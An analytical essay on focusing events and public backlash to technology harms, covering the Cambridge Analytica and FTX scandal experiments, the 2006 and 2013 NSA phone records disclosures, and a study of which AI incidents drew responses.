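In political science, a **focusing event** is a sudden, striking event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on why the US government takes up some problems and ignores others. The book drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. Kingdon observed that statistics often fail to move officials, and that a problem needs a push, which may come from a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on. The CT scanner, for example, became a symbol of the rising cost of medicine because people already had a vague sense that expensive machines were driving up bills.

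That definition is too broad to test. Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In Birkland's definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that greater harm to them is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

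Many technology harms do not fit this definition. Horizon's faults caused damage for years, and the Post Office heard complaints about them long before the public did. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) drops the requirements that the harm be concentrated and that everyone learn of it at once, so that financial crises and corporate scandals count. The paper points out that Goldman Sachs knew the market was falling in 2008 well before the public did, and the crash still put financial regulation on the agenda.

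The looser definition suits technology better, but it can become circular. If an event counts as focusing because it attracted attention, saying that focusing events attract attention explains nothing. Birkland avoids this by using the word "potential", which allows for events that had all the features of a focusing event but did not attract attention.

### A problem, a remedy and a political opening

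Kingdon argued that problems, remedies and politics develop largely independently of each other. Many problems compete for officials' attention. Specialists and campaigners work out remedies, sometimes long before anyone in power wants them. Politics here means which party governs, what interest groups want and how officials read the national mood. A "window of opportunity" opens when somebody can attach an available remedy to a recognized problem while the politics are favourable. The window soon closes, so people who already have a proposal drafted, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", have a large advantage.

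In January 2024 the Horizon affair had all three elements. A judge had established the problem in 2019, Parliament could quash the convictions with a single law, and an election was due. In 2009 the problem was still in dispute, and few politicians would have proposed a remedy for people the courts had convicted.

People do not agree on a remedy for school shootings. According to DeLeo and colleagues, groups on each side of a bitter dispute fill the debate with their own account of the problem and their own solution, partly to crowd out others. More attention then leads to more argument without producing a law.

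DeLeo and colleagues also list features that make an event more influential, including severity and suddenness. Suddenness adds influence partly because it supports the claim that nobody could have foreseen the event, which lets the officials responsible treat the harm as bad luck. But bad luck makes people less angry than ignored warnings do, so suddenness can draw attention to a failure while weakening the backlash.

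A single event is often not enough to create an opportunity for policy change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods and other disasters suggesting that these opportunities arise as experience accumulates, and that the experience of neighbouring places can contribute. The towns that cancelled their Flock cameras in 2026 may be an example, since each cancellation gave the next council a precedent.

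Many laws passed after disasters just put more money into existing programmes, so even a new law does not show that a government has dealt with the problem.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concedes that the original theory was too mechanical because it implied that an event teaches governments about the real problem behind it. Birkland now thinks that a large event becomes a symbol, which each side interprets in the way that suits it. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for example, different countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power. People who want change hurry to present the event as proof that existing policy failed. Their opponents try to delay, so that the debate moves from alarm to the cost of acting.

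On this view, an event can break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but it doesn't guarantee either. The claim is hard to refute because it allows for almost any outcome. But it does suggest looking, before an event happens, for a stalled proposal that somebody is ready to revive.

### What an article about Cambridge Analytica did to opinion

Political pressure for technology regulation is often missing because most voters seldom think about the subject, while the companies have a constant interest in it. Culpepper and colleagues asked whether a corporate scandal could change this. A scandal might make voters want different policies, or it might raise the issue's salience, so that they care more about a policy they already favoured. Salience matters because politicians have little reason to offend a powerful industry over something voters like in principle but ignore when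 they vote.

They tested the idea with the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. In March 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about their politics and their views on technology companies. Ten days later it invited them back, and 72 percent returned, a total of 3,986 people, with about 1,000 in each country.

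The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of two articles. One, based on press coverage in the person's country, described the scandal and the court cases that followed. The other was a neutral article about the business of a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France. Both articles were about a company, so the mere mention of big business could not explain any difference in the answers.

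Participants then answered questions on five-point scales. Their support for regulation was the average of their answers to four statements, such as that government should stop technology companies profiting from people's private information. In a single question, they rated how important the regulation of technology companies was to them personally. They also rated how likely they were in the coming year to join a protest about these companies, sign an online petition, contact their representative or look for more information.

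| Outcome | Effect of the scandal article compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | +0.32 in the US, +0.10 in the UK, also up in France and Germany |
| Personal importance of the issue | +0.44 overall, and up to +0.55 in the US and France |
| Anger | +1.58 overall |
| Intention to take part in politics | Up overall, in Germany and in the US; no clear change in France or the UK |

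The effects on regulation are moderate. Because the score averages four answers, a rise of 0.10 is equivalent to two in five people moving one answer up one step. A rise of 0.32 is equivalent to an average of between one and two steps per person in total across the four questions. The American result surprised the researchers, who had predicted no effect there because the largest technology companies are American.

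People on the left and right reacted similarly in all four countries. Culpepper and colleagues had expected this because parties have not taken fixed positions on technology regulation, and a corporate scandal usually has a villain that every party can denounce.

### How large the shift in support was

To show what the change might mean for a reform, the researchers counted people with an average score above 4 as "strong supporters" of regulation. Among those who read the scandal article, the share of strong supporters rose from 36 to 50 percent for centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 percent for progressives. The researchers conclude that the article created majority support across the political spectrum.

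These percentages are weaker evidence than the comparisons between articles because they cover only people who read the scandal article, before and after they read it. Answering the same questions twice in ten days can itself change people's answers. If strong support also rose by, say, four points among readers of the neutral article, the scandal would account for 10 of the 14 points among centrists and conservatives.

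The cut-off also makes small changes look large. Someone who chose 4 out of 5 on all four statements did not count as a strong supporter, but changing one answer to 5 made them one. A 14-point rise could come from 14 people in 100 each changing one answer by one step. The average scores show that opinion moved more than that, but the percentages do not mean that one in seven people changed their minds about regulation. Also, 50 percent is at best a bare majority.

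Culpepper and colleagues also see suggestive evidence that scandals activate people who normally ignore politics. Among those who read the scandal article, the people for whom the issue became more important had started with very little intention of taking part, and they then reported a large increase. They also trusted government less than the other readers and felt less able to influence big business.

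Chance could produce much of the same pattern. People's answers vary a little from day to day, so those who happened to answer unusually low the first time will tend to answer higher the second time, whatever they read in between. The group whose answers rose will therefore include many people whose first answers were unusually low. Comparing this group with people whose answers rose after the neutral article would help to separate the two explanations.

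Participants also answered just after reading the article, when its effect was probably strongest. But the scandal was five years old and had been widely reported in all four countries, so many participants presumably knew about it already. A new scandal might have affected them more.

### Whether anger explains the effect

Culpepper and colleagues think that scandals work through anger. They estimated its role much as Bigman and colleagues estimated the role of perceived prejudice. The article raised anger by 1.576 points. To estimate how much of the article's effect on an outcome went through anger, they multiplied that increase by how much higher the outcome was for each extra point of anger among people who had read the same article.

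| Outcome | Change per point of anger | Multiplied by 1.576 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulation | 0.144 | 0.23 |
| Personal importance of the issue | 0.194 | 0.31 |
| Intention to take part in politics | 0.214 | 0.34 |

They report that anger accounts for more than 99 percent of the effect on all three outcomes. This is possible for support for regulation, since the 0.23 attributed to anger is roughly midway between the British and American effects. For the importance of the issue, it does not match their other figures. The article raised importance by 0.44, and the 0.31 attributed to anger is only about 70 percent of that. The remaining 30 percent would have to come from something else, such as learning a fact about Facebook that made the subject seem more important.

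A more basic weakness, which the prejudice study shares, is that the researchers randomly assigned who read about the scandal but could not randomly assign anger. Among those readers, the angrier people may have already disliked Facebook or read more attentively, and either could also make someone want regulation. To test the effect of anger directly, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts in versions written to provoke more or less anger.

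The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected readers separately from the original scandal. Readers angry that a company got away with something have a specific reason to want stricter law.

The article raised support for regulation by 0.316 among people who had reported little anger at technology companies in the first survey, and by 0.125 among those who had reported a lot. This is evidence against the objection that scandals only stir up people who are already angry. The difference between the groups may be partly because the angry group already wanted regulation and had less room to move up the scale.

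The experiment starts with people already reading an article about the scandal. Culpepper and colleagues say they do not try to explain which corporate scandals attract public attention, and most scandals never get enough coverage for such an article to reach millions of people.

### When the villain belongs to a party

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, owing up to $8 billion to more than a million creditors. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in that year's elections. A court later convicted him of fraud.

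When FTX collapsed, researchers had already collected background data on a panel of Americans and were waiting for a suitable corporate scandal to study. They began questioning 2,036 of these people within two weeks of the bankruptcy, and questioned 1,679 of them again the following March. About two-thirds of the panel could identify FTX as a story that had been in the news. They were only slightly more in favour of regulating cryptocurrency than the rest, averaging 3.76 against 3.68 on a five-point scale, but the results differed by party.

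Around the time of the March survey, the researchers ran an experiment with 968 other Americans, about half of whom presumably read an article about FTX and the rest a neutral one. The FTX article drew on both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and carried no newspaper's name. It described Bankman-Fried's secret diversion of customers' money and the lack of clear rules for cryptocurrency.

| Effect on support for cryptocurrency regulation | Democrats | Republicans |
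|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the scandal, compared with not knowing | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Reading the researchers' article, compared with a neutral one | None | +0.23 |

The two methods gave opposite results for Republicans. When people came across the scandal in their usual news, it was associated with more support for regulation among Democrats and less among Republicans. When everyone read the same article, only Republicans changed their views, and they became more supportive of regulation.

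The most likely explanation is that Republicans and Democrats had heard different stories. The researchers counted words in two months of coverage and found that *The New York Times* and MSNBC focused far more on regulation than on morality, while the *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News did the reverse. When asked in March what had caused the collapse, 41 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats blamed the executives' moral failings, while 14 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation. People who think a dishonest executive caused the harm will want that person in prison and may see no need for a new rule.

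Among right-leaning people, 26 percent of those who learned about FTX from a left-leaning outlet blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12 percent of those who learned about it from a right-leaning outlet. That fits the explanation, but conservatives who read *The New York Times* probably differ from other conservatives in many ways.

The survey cannot show that the scandal changed anyone's mind, because the researchers wrote their questions on cryptocurrency regulation only after FTX collapsed and had no earlier answers to compare. The analysis controlled for income, political knowledge and news habits, but Republicans who followed the story may still have disliked regulation more than other Republicans all along. The experiment avoids this problem, but participants had to read an article that many would never have chosen. Democrats' views may have stayed the same because their support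 for regulation already averaged 4.18 out of 5.

After FTX collapsed, the parties agreed on the wrongdoing, with 70 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans in one poll saying a court should convict Bankman-Fried. But the parties disagreed about the remedy, and Kingdon would not expect a policy window to open without agreement on one. No rush to regulate cryptocurrency followed, and existing law was enough to send Bankman-Fried to prison for 25 years.

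Facebook was a less partisan target than FTX in early 2023. Culpepper and colleagues note that the heads of the largest technology companies have since appeared prominently at President Trump's second inauguration. If voters come to associate these companies with one party, a new scandal at one of them could divide people as FTX did. But politicians of both parties attacked the plate-reader company Flock in 2026, so such a division is not inevitable.

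### Why most threatened communities do not protest

Ticking a box that says one might join a protest doesn't commit anyone to joining. Studies of actual protest usually start from famous movements, so they leave out the places where no protest happened, just as studying only the scandals that succeeded leaves out the ones that failed. McAdam and Boudet (2012), in *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects*, a chapter of their book *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, instead started from places where people had a reason to protest, whether or not they did.

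One study covered 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects, such as terminals for liquefied natural gas. Federal law required a formal review of each project because it posed significant environmental risks. Residents therefore had an official, public warning, which most people harmed by a technology never get.

In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam reports that only one of the 20 communities produced a real opposition movement, and that it was short-lived and tame. Of the 28 protests held across all 20 communities, 24 took place in that one. Nobody was arrested or hurt. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

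Boudet and the sociologist Rachel Wright report a much higher figure in *To Act or Not to Act* (2012), with movements in ten of 20 such communities. The difference appears to come from what counts as a movement. If the two sets of communities are the same, most of the ten must have opposed their projects in quieter ways, because only four protests took place outside the most active community. The share that mobilized was 5 percent by a strict standard and 50 percent by a loose one. Twenty cases are too few to settle either figure precisely, since one movement in 20 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were a fifth.

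Wright and Boudet used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that led to mobilization. In this method, researchers score each community from 0 to 1 on each condition, such as resources (having organizations with money and volunteers). A community's score for a combination is its lowest score on any condition in it, so a community that scores 0.8 for resources and 0.3 for political opportunity scores 0.3 for having both. The researchers then check which combinations reliably go with mobilization. McAdam and Boudet call these combinations "recipes".

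*What Makes People Mobilize*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that communities were more likely to mobilize against a project if they had no similar industry already or had fought a similar project before. Wright and Boudet think both conditions made a project look more threatening. The communities that mobilized also had resources and political opportunities, but these were not enough on their own.

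The first condition resembles Slovic's finding that people worry more about unfamiliar hazards, though it concerns what residents did, not how they rated a risk. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, which leaves little more than one community for each, so the combinations identified are best treated as hypotheses.

### What a movement needs

McAdam concludes that an objective threat is a poor predictor of protest and that other things also have to happen. People first have to see the situation as a threat to them or as an opportunity to change something. Whether they do depends on how they talk about it with each other, and some groups never reach a shared view.

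They also need a sense of belonging together and an organization to act through. They usually get these by turning an existing group to a new purpose, which McAdam calls "social appropriation". The American civil rights movement did this with Black churches, although many had been conservative institutions that focused on the afterlife. Finally, the group has to choose tactics that go beyond the usual channels. Ministers in Montgomery, Alabama, asked their congregations to stop riding the city's segregated buses, and McAdam doubts that the movement would have started there if they had only asked them to write letters.

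An experiment by William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina, published in 1982, shows how hard the early steps are. They invited 33 groups of strangers to discuss "community standards", supposedly to help with a court case in which an oil company was taking away a man's petrol station. The person running each session pressed the participants more and more openly for statements that favoured the company, until they could all see that it was using them. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted. Gamson and colleagues found that, to resist, groups needed to agree that they faced an injustice and to feel that they were a group, which is difficult for people who have just met.

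People harmed by data collection are usually in a worse position than Gamson's participants, because they never meet. Shoppers who pay different prices for the same eggs share no church, union or neighbourhood, and most do not know the others exist. The postmasters at least had an occupation in common, but Bates and others still took about ten years after Horizon arrived to found their alliance.

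Having few protesters matters less when a small group can get a decision from an official body, as opponents of Flock's cameras could from their town councils. Someone who wants Congress to pass a privacy law, however, has to persuade legislators from across the country, most of whom will never hear from their voters about it.

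## Two surveillance practices that were each exposed twice

In 2006 a newspaper described a surveillance programme, and the law did not change. In 2013 another newspaper published a secret document about the same programme, and two years later Congress limited it. The public also learned twice that a company had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, but reacted strongly only the second time. Each practice was much the same both times, so the size of the harm cannot explain why the second exposure caused a much stronger reaction.

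### The phone records in 2006

On 11 May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. The records listed who had called whom and when, but not what the callers said. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and published no document.

The report was largely right. The agency had been collecting the records since October 2001 on President Bush's authority, without a court order, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. But that day Bush would neither confirm nor deny the story and called the government's intelligence work lawful (ABC News, *Government Monitoring About 200 Million Americans' Calls*, 2006). Within a week, BellSouth and Verizon had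 both denied handing over records (Rash, *Verizon Denies Sending Records to NSA*, 2006).

At the end of June, *USA Today* reported that members of the congressional intelligence committees had confirmed the database existed. The paper also said it could not confirm that BellSouth or Verizon had contracted to supply data for it (CBS News' *USA Today Revisits, Slightly Revises, Telephone Database Story*). A casual reader would have seen two companies deny the story and the newspaper retreat from it.

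The programme had organized opponents from the start. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed coordinated complaints about the three companies and asked for investigations in 20 states, according to JURIST's *Illinois lawsuit over NSA phone records turnover dismissed* (2006). Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, planned to question phone company executives but shelved the plan in June after Vice President Dick Cheney lobbied other Republicans on the committee.

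Customers who sued were hampered by the lack of official proof. To sue in an American federal court, people have to show that the conduct they object to affects them personally, a requirement called "standing". The writer Studs Terkel and others therefore needed AT&T to say whether it was handing over their records, but the government insisted that this was a state secret. In July the federal judge Matthew Kennelly dismissed their suit, *Terkel v. AT&T Corp*, because nobody in authority had publicly confirmed or denied the programme.

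Days earlier, another federal judge, Vaughn Walker, had let a similar suit against AT&T go ahead. That suit mainly concerned the interception of calls and emails, which the government had already admitted, while the suit that failed relied on a newspaper report. The comparison is not perfect, because Terkel's group asked only for an order against future collection, where evidence about the past counts for less.

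The reporting mainly gave the programme firmer legal cover. The phone companies had been nervous since December 2005, when *The New York Times* revealed that the agency was intercepting calls without warrants. Once *USA Today* began asking about phone records, officials sought a court order compelling the companies to cooperate. They used Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and argued that everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed all of them to find the few that mattered. A judge of the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance approved the request on 24 May, 13 days after the story, without a written opinion. Collection continued throughout, and in 2008 Congress shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their help with surveillance.

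In 2009, the secret court learned of the most serious known breach of the programme's rules. The court's orders let analysts search the records only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. The government admitted that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met that test. The judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that the agency's excuse "strains credulity". The public could not react because it did not learn of the breach until after Snowden's leaks.

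### The same programme in 2013

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of Snowden's documents, a secret court order requiring part of Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The government confirmed the programme the next day. The story also contradicted the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, who had told a Senate hearing in March that the agency did not knowingly collect any kind of data on millions of Americans.

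The ACLU was a Verizon customer and sued six days after the story appeared. The leaked order showed that the government had the group's records, so standing was no longer an obstacle. A judge dismissed the case in December 2013 for other reasons, but in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) the Second Circuit held that Section 215 had never authorized the programme. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote that Americans "first learned" of it on 5 June 2013. He overlooked the earlier report in *USA Today*, which suggests that an unconfirmed report had counted for little.

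The programme's legal basis was, if anything, stronger in 2013 than when *USA Today* first described it, since a court had by then approved it dozens of times. The reaction was nevertheless larger in 2013.

### How much opinion differed

Polls taken within days of each story gave similar results. The table combines results from Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013), Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) and Gallup's *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006), which also reports an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll.

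| Question | May 2006 | June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the programme (Gallup) | 43% | 37% |
| Disapprove of the programme (Gallup) | 51% | 53% |
| Acceptable way to investigate terrorism (ABC/*Post*, then Pew/*Post*) | 63% | 56% |
| Following the story very or somewhat closely (Gallup) | 67% | 64% |
| Following the story very closely (Pew) | 33% | 27% |

In both 2006 and 2013, a majority accepted the programme when the question stressed terrorism, and a majority disapproved when Gallup asked whether they approved. That gap is unsurprising given Pew Research Center's wording experiment. Support was six or seven points lower in 2013 on both measures, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. The questions also changed between the two years. Gallup's 2013 version, for example, also covered internet communications. The public paid no more attention in 2013 than in 2006.

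Gallup's polls show the same partisan reversal as Pew's surveys. Approval fell from 72 to 32 percent among Republicans and rose from 20 to 49 percent among Democrats, so the two shifts largely cancelled out in the national figures.

Some measures did change. In 2006, 54 percent thought the programme definitely or probably broke the law, yet only 22 percent said they would be very concerned if the government had their own records. In 2013, 35 percent said they would be very concerned about their privacy if the government had logs of their calls or internet use. The 2013 question mentioned privacy rights, which probably raised the number. Demand for scrutiny was high both times. In 2006, 62 percent wanted immediate hearings, and in 2013, Fox News' *Mixed views on NSA surveillance program* found that 71 percent of voters wanted Congress to keep investigating.

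Opinion turned against the programme only slowly. Approval was 48 percent in mid-June (Pew Research Center 2013) and 50 percent in July. By January 2014, after seven months of further leaks, it had fallen to 40 percent in another Pew survey. Attitudes to anti-terrorism policy in general had changed by the summer of 2013. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) found that 47 percent worried more that these policies restricted civil liberties too much, and 35 percent that they protected the country too little. In October 2010 the figures had been 32 and 47 percent. Pew had not asked the question in between, so the leaks may not account for the whole change.

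### Who forced the change

With opinion so evenly divided, the pressure for reform came mostly from people with official powers or commercial interests. In July 2013 the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to cut back the collection, by 217 votes to 205. Thirteen senators of both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate, which it had only recently become able to do. The board had no members from 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the *Guardian*'s story.

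The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that the programme was illegal and should end. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. This finding undercut the government's best argument, that the programme stopped attacks.

President Obama tightened the rules that month. Analysts had been able to search three steps out from a suspect's number, to the contacts of contacts of contacts. Obama cut this to two steps, which would reduce the reach of one search from about a million people to about 10,000 if everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped. He also required a judge to approve each starting number.

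Congress still could not agree on a law. In November 2014 a reform bill won 58 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. But Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so supporters of surveillance came to need a new law as much as its critics did. The appeals court ruled on 7 May that the programme was illegal but left it running, partly because the expiry date was so close, according to the law firm Orrick (2015). Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June. Under the act, the phone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask for those connected to particular numbers. The court then had to consider whether the act had left it anything to decide (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Wake-Up Call* (2015)).

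*USA Today*'s story had come at a much worse moment for reform, just after what Kingdon would call a policy window had closed. Congress had renewed Section 215 in March 2006, two months earlier, after a long public debate in which nobody mentioned that officials planned to use it to collect everyone's phone records.

Foreign governments and internet companies added pressure in 2013, mostly because other documents from Snowden described how the agency obtained emails and files from companies such as Google and spied on foreign leaders. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, put off a state visit to Washington. In December, eight large American internet companies, which had foreign customers to lose, publicly called for limits on surveillance. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement under which many firms sent Europeans' data to the United States. Foreign anger may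 have helped keep the subject in the news, but Congress ended only the bulk collection that affected Americans most directly and left in place the law behind the collection of foreigners' emails.

### The Facebook data in 2015 and 2018

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, paid about 270,000 people to take a personality test through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about users' friends as well, so the app reached as many as 87 million people, an average of more than 300 others for each participant. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica.

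The *Guardian* reported this on 11 December 2015. Its reporter Harry Davies, drawing on documents, wrote that the firm had used data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their permission, to help Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Facebook said it was investigating. It removed the app and asked Kogan and the firm to delete the data, but did not tell the users. Few other outlets pursued the story, and no regulator acted on it publicly.

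On 17 March 2018 the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s sister paper, and *The New York Times* reported the same data harvest, which they estimated had affected 50 million people. The story quickly became one of the largest corporate scandals of the decade. Three things were new. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, described the project under his own name and supplied documents. The firm had since worked for Donald Trump's winning presidential campaign. Facebook was already in trouble because it had admitted in 2017 that Russians had bought political advertisements on the site during that campaign. Days later Channel 4 News broadcast undercover film of the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, discussing how to entrap politicians.

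The suspicion that the data had affected the election was enough to cause a scandal, although the evidence was weak. Trump campaign officials said they had relied on the Republican Party's own data, and Britain's data regulator later concluded that the firm's methods were mostly standard.

Facebook's shares fell about 7 percent on the first trading day but had recovered by the middle of May. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April, and Cambridge Analytica closed in May. Britain's regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law allowed. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for breaking a 2012 privacy settlement. Investors had expected a similar fine, and the share price rose when news of the amount leaked.

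The effect on legislation is harder to measure. The scandal helped California pass a broad privacy law in June 2018, since Facebook stopped funding opposition to a similar ballot proposal that spring. But campaigners had begun collecting signatures for that proposal before the scandal. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted it two years earlier. Congress held hearings but passed no general privacy law, although voters' support for one may well have grown, as Culpepper and colleagues' experiment with an article on the scandal suggests.

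### Whether people changed their behaviour

Most Facebook users stayed. Daily users in the United States and Canada held steady at about 185 million through 2018. In Europe the number fell by about four million over the summer, which Facebook blamed on the EU's new privacy regulation, and recovered by the end of the year. In a Pew survey in spring 2018, 42 percent of American users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26 percent said they had deleted the app from their phone. The survey had no comparable figures from before the scandal, and people who delete the app can reinstall it or use the website.

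People cannot opt out of NSA surveillance, but they can avoid doing things online that might attract the agency's interest. Researchers call this a "chilling effect". Jonathon Penney (2016) looked for this effect in the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had been rising and were at about 3 million a month just before Snowden's leaks. They fell to about 2.2 million within two months and stayed lower for more than a year. Articles on other subjects did not show the same drop.

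This is suggestive, but other causes could explain part of it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent unusual numbers of people to articles on terrorism, and those numbers would have fallen anyway. Wikipedia's traffic also tends to dip in summer. The counts left out visits from phones while readers were moving to phones, though that should have affected the comparison articles too. The counts also covered readers of English everywhere, without separating out Americans.

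Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the leaks, searches for the riskiest terms fell by a few percent compared with the rest. This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after count because anything that affected all searches equally would cancel out. But Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, and a change in the news can also reduce interest in terrorism. Marthews chairs a campaign group that opposes mass surveillance.

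Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Sören Preibusch (2015), using data on Americans' web use, found that interest in privacy rose after the leaks but soon faded. In a Pew survey published that year, 34 percent of the adults who had heard of the surveillance said they had taken at least one step to hide their information, which could be as little as changing a setting on one site.

Together, the studies make a small chilling effect plausible and a large, lasting one unlikely. Even if the effect is real, it may be closer to digital resignation than to backlash, since a person who stops reading about al-Qaeda puts no pressure on the government. The studies began with the 2013 leaks, so they cannot show whether the 2006 report changed behaviour less than the leaks did.

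### Which differences could explain the outcomes

The table compares the four exposures.

| | Phone records, 2006 | Phone records, 2013 | Facebook data, 2015 | Facebook data, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Unnamed sources, no official confirmation | Leaked court order, officially confirmed | Documents | Documents, a named insider and undercover film |
| Victims | Tens of millions of phone customers | Most Americans with a phone | Tens of millions of users | 50 million users, later up to 87 million |
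| Villain | The NSA and three phone companies, two of which denied it | The NSA and an official who had misled the Senate | A little-known consultancy | The same consultancy and Facebook |
| Timing | Two months after Congress renewed Section 215 | Two years before Section 215 expired | Early in the primary campaign | After Trump's victory, with Facebook already under scrutiny |
| Organized allies | The ACLU and customers who sued | The ACLU, senators of both parties, internet companies | Few | Privacy campaigners, British MPs, regulators |
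| Ready remedy | None close to passing | Let the law expire, or leave the records with the companies | A 2012 settlement that regulators did not use | The same settlement, and a ballot proposal in California |

The number of victims cannot explain much, because it hardly changed within either pair. The other five conditions all became more favourable to a backlash the second time, in both pairs. Any one of them, or any combination, could have made the difference, so both pairs fit 31 possible explanations (2⁵ − 1). A third pair of the same kind would not narrow these down. To do that, researchers would need cases in which, for example, the proof improved but the timing did not.

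The *Guardian* had documents in 2015, so documents alone were not enough to cause a scandal. Trump's victory was not enough either. In March 2017, after he had won, the *Intercept*, an American news site, reported that Cambridge Analytica's parent company had obtained data on 30 million Facebook users and linked the company to Trump's campaign, but no scandal followed. Wylie is therefore a strong candidate for what made 2018 different, though Facebook's reputation had also worsened in the intervening year.

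The ACLU's failure in 2006 shows that organized allies can achieve little without proof they can use in court. The Senate votes of 2014 and 2015 suggest that the expiry date mattered, since the proof, the villain and the allies were much the same for both. But Republicans took control of the Senate and the appeals court ruled between the two votes, so the expiry date was not the only difference.

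The Facebook story might have drawn more attention if the *Guardian* had published it in a quieter week. A mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, had killed 14 people nine days before, and governments agreed the Paris climate accord the day after. Nyhan's findings on news congestion make this a reasonable guess, but it can't be tested with a single story.

In each pair, the first exposure also changed what the second could reveal. By 2018, part of the charge against Facebook was that it had known about the harvest since 2015 and not told the people affected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $100 million for telling investors during those years that misuse of data was only a possibility. Clapper's answer to the Senate likewise became a scandal only because the agency had continued the programme in secret after 2006. A company or agency that gets through a first exposure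 by saying little may give its critics a stronger case the next time.

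## How the public has reacted to AI incidents so far

The phone records and the Facebook data show in detail how the public reacted to two practices. AI now provides the larger number of cases researchers need to see how the public usually reacts to a new technology's failures. One study sorted nearly a thousand recorded AI incidents by whether anyone responded, and since 2025 four kinds of AI harm have attracted enough attention to compare.

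### Which recorded incidents drew a response

*From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 study by Richards, Benn and Zilka, covers all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held on 10 March 2025. In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that described a response to an incident. By the time of the study they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, or 5 percent of the incidents in the database. One incident accounted for 28 of those reports, and 25 incidents had one each.

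The researchers sorted the incidents by whether the system's developer and deployer were known. The table adds rough counts calculated from their percentages.

| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with responses | Approximate count with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% | 14 of 90 |
| The same organization | 45% | 33% | 16 of 430 |
| All other cases | 46% | 38% | 18 of 440 |

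Incidents with no known culprit were about four times as likely as others to draw a response. This is surprising, because people usually need someone to blame before they get angry. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The researchers suggest that victims of deepfakes had no legal remedy, which led other people to demand one.

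If the 48 incidents had been spread at random, only four or five would have fallen in the first row, so chance cannot easily explain the number there. About 22 would have fallen in the second row. The actual number is six lower, which could easily be luck.

The tags are also an imperfect measure of public reaction. The editors meant to record official statements by the companies responsible, but only five of the 163 reports were such statements. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the others described the reactions of victims, campaigners and politicians, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. The top row must consist entirely of other people's reactions, because no company can make a statement when nobody knows who is responsible. The lower rows mix the two. Company statements may inflate those rows,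 or the editors may have overlooked public anger because they were looking for company statements.

Besides relying on news coverage, the database has a timing problem. The editors began tagging in 2023, just as cheap image generators were making deepfakes common, so older kinds of incident were less likely to be tagged. The study is best used as a source of cases, and its percentages as rough indications.

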